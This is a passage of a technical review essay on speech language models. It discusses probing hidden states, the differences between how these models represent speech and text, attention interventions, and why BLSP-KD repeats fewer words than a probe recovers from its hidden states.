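They had trained one of their models, a version of wav2vec 2.0, to identify speakers. In its top layers, the full description explained nearly all the variation, but it explained almost none once the speaker's identity was removed. Leaving out the speech sounds made hardly any difference, yet an ordinary linear probe could still identify speech sounds in those layers much more accurately than always guessing the most common one would.

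A toy example shows how this can happen. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. The first is 10 or −10 depending on the speaker, and the second is 0.1 or −0.1 depending on whether the word is "cup" or "cub". A probe can tell the two words apart perfectly from the sign of the second number, but that number accounts for only about 0.01% of the hidden state's variance.

A property that explains so little can still matter, because the next layer could multiply the second number by 1,000. Shen and colleagues describe their method as observational and don't claim it reveals causes. The comparison between properties also depends on how detailed each property's description is. When Shen and colleagues cut the description of a word from 100 numbers to 25, the word's contribution fell to 57% of what it had been.

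For BLSP-KD, this method could compare the current word with the words likely to come next. The current word may explain much of layer 0 and very little of layer 32, and the flat probe scores would not show that change.

### Similar hidden states, different answers

Hidden states for speech can also resemble those for text without leading to the same answer. In *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*, Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026) gave four speech language models the same questions as recordings and as text. They measured similarity with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which is high when positions that are close together in one set of hidden states are also close together in the other. Speech and text became similar in the middle layers of two models, Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o, but the similarity stayed weak in Qwen2-Audio.

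Qwen2.5-Omni still answered less accurately from speech. On a set of reasoning questions, it got 72.7% right from text and 59.9% from recordings. Most of the difference came from puzzles about who is lying, where the scores were 89.6% and 52.0%.

To find where the answers diverge, Hsu and colleagues calculated each layer's margin, which is the probability of the correct answer minus that of the most probable wrong answer. If "yes" is correct and has a probability of 0.7 against 0.3 for "no", the margin is 0.4. They then subtracted the margin for speech from the margin for text and averaged the difference over the last six layers.

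The average was +0.1351 for the 233 questions that the model got right only from text and −0.2301 for the 107 that it got right only from speech, a difference of 0.3652 (95% interval 0.2867 to 0.4426). Some difference is expected, because the groups were defined by which input led to the right answer. The difference is visible in the late layers, but this comparison does not show what caused it.

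Hsu and colleagues also changed the model's attention directly. Just before Qwen2.5-Omni answers, its attention is spread over many more positions for speech than for text. They made it more concentrated in the last six layers by replacing each attention weight $p_j$ within the recording with

$$p'_j = \frac{p_j^{1/\tau}}{\sum_k p_k^{1/\tau}}, \qquad \tau = 0.6$$

and then rescaling the weights so that the recording as a whole got as much attention as before. For example, weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.73, 0.23 and 0.04. The model had to answer with the letter X or Y, and the researchers varied which letter stood for which answer and the order of the instructions.

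In all four set-ups, the model's scores for the two letters moved further apart, by an average of 0.008 to 0.033. The same change in the middle layers had a clear positive effect in only one set-up. Late attention therefore affects how strongly the model prefers one answer, but the effect is small. The measure also doesn't depend on whether that answer is correct, so the experiment doesn't show that sharper attention would make the model more accurate.

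In another test, the researchers sped up the recordings by 20%. Qwen2.5-Omni then correctly answered 61 of the 178 questions it had got right from text but wrong from speech. Speeding up the audio adds no words, so the original recordings must already have had enough information. The encoder may have represented the faster speech better, or the language model may have made better use of it. Accuracy over all 1,000 questions rose by only 2.2 points, so the model also missed some questions it had answered correctly at the original speed.

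### Why the model repeats fewer words than the probe recovers

The best version of BLSP-KD had a 9.5% word error rate when prompted to repeat the words and 4.2% with the probe. The 5.3-point difference is about 2,800 word errors on LibriSpeech test-clean. Some of it may arise because the probe predicts unclear words from context. The rest could come from poor instruction following, from words stored in a form that the language model can't use well, or from mistakes that build up as it generates text.

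Copying written transcripts adds at most 1.5 points of error, so poor instruction following could explain most of the gap between prompt and probe only if the model follows instructions less well when it receives speech. The results hint that it does, because the gap is smaller in the versions trained to respond to speech under an instruction, although that training involved continuing text rather than repeating it. At layer 32, the gap is 7.7 points for the version trained with only the input KL loss, 5.3 for the version with both losses and 3.5 for the version with only the response KL loss.

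The way speech vectors encode words could matter because the language model, Qwen, is frozen. To repeat "fairly", its attention has to find the right speech vector and pass on the word in a form that the output layer turns into "fairly". Qwen learned to do this with text embeddings. If the speech vectors differ from those embeddings, a new probe can learn to read them, but Qwen can't adapt.

Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Modality Gap*, tried to correct the form of such vectors in four speech language models. For each question, they found the three speech vectors that matched the text worst and turned them to point in the same direction as the corresponding text vectors. Accuracy on spoken questions rose in three models, for example from 45.75% to 49.19%, and fell in the fourth from 36.53% to 32.91%. One model had confused "Brittany" with "Britain" in a question,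 and it understood the question after the correction.

This is weak evidence about form, because the new direction comes from the correct text. If the speech vector had lost the difference between "Brittany" and "Britain", the change would have restored it. The improvement could therefore come from putting the words in a more readable form or from supplying words that were missing.

BLSP-KD's translations suggest that the language model can use many of the words it fails to repeat. Wang and colleagues scored each system's translations by their overlap with those that the same language model produced from the correct transcripts. BLSP-KD scored 47.2 and 53.6 out of 100 on two test sets, while the cascade with the comparable recogniser scored 45.9 and 51.6. That recogniser's error rate on LibriSpeech is only 5.4%. If BLSP-KD could use only the words it repeats correctly, its translations would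 probably be worse than the cascade's.

Another possible explanation for the translations is that a speech vector can remain ambiguous, whereas a recogniser has to choose between words such as "cup" and "cub". If the recogniser chooses wrongly, the language model receives the wrong word. With an ambiguous vector, the language model can use the rest of the sentence to decide. BLSP-KD could therefore translate better without having kept more of the exact words. On general questions about recordings, the two systems were almost equal, at 45.8 and 45.2.

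Compounding errors could explain the whole gap even if they affected very few recordings. The language model writes one token at a time, each based on its earlier output, so a wrong word can lead to a paraphrase, an invented continuation or endless repetition. If each failed answer contained 50 extra errors, 56 failures, or about 2% of the 2,620 recordings, would add 2,800 errors. Wang and colleagues report only the average error rate, so their results can't rule this out.

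A simple test would be to give the model the correct words up to each point and check whether it predicts the next one. If the error rate fell to about 4%, most of the gap would come from mistakes building up. If it stayed near 9.5%, it would be more likely that the model stores the words in a form it can't read. The correct earlier words would also help the model guess the next one, so the same test on written transcripts would be a useful comparison.

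The present evidence does not establish a single explanation. The translations are weak evidence against the idea that the model fails mainly because it stores the words in a form it cannot read. The written baselines are evidence against a general inability to copy. Both results would be consistent with a small number of answers failing badly.

### Correcting transcripts with hidden states

If a model's hidden states contain words that it fails to write, developers might be able to use those states to correct its transcripts. *Listen to the Latents* (Hsu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses hidden states for correction but doesn't read the missing words from them.

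Their main model, Phi-4-Multimodal, was built by adding speech recognition to a text model, Phi-4-Mini, which remains available unchanged. At each step of a transcript, they give both models the words so far, but only the speech model gets the recording. They compare the direction and length of the two models' hidden states. A certain pattern in the middle layers tends to occur at names and other words that depend heavily on context.

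When the pattern appears, the method considers five possible continuations instead of one and scores each token with a mixture of the two models' predictions:

$$0.8\,\log p_{\text{speech}} + 0.2\,\log p_{\text{text}}$$

The hidden states only determine where to look for a mistake. The replacement comes from the speech model's ordinary output probabilities and the text model's probabilities.

Averaged over eight test sets, the method had an error rate on names of 17.69%, compared with 18.29% for a standard search that keeps five continuations throughout. The overall word error rate hardly changed, from 6.36% to 6.35%. Mixing in the text model's predictions at every token raised it to 9.11%, because the text model has no access to the recording and often assigns a higher probability to a plausible but wrong word.

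The standard search lowered the WER from 6.57% to 6.36%, and the error rate on names from 19.55% to 18.29%, compared with always choosing the most likely next token. This suggests that the model had given some correct words a reasonable probability even though it omitted them when it always chose the most likely token. But the search removed only about 3% of all errors. Phi-4-Multimodal also had extensive training in transcription, so the share could be quite different in BLSP-KD.

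The most direct check for BLSP-KD would be to compare the probe's transcript with the prompted answer word by word. Where only the probe is right, the comparison could show whether the model wrote a synonym, skipped the word or had already diverged from the sentence.
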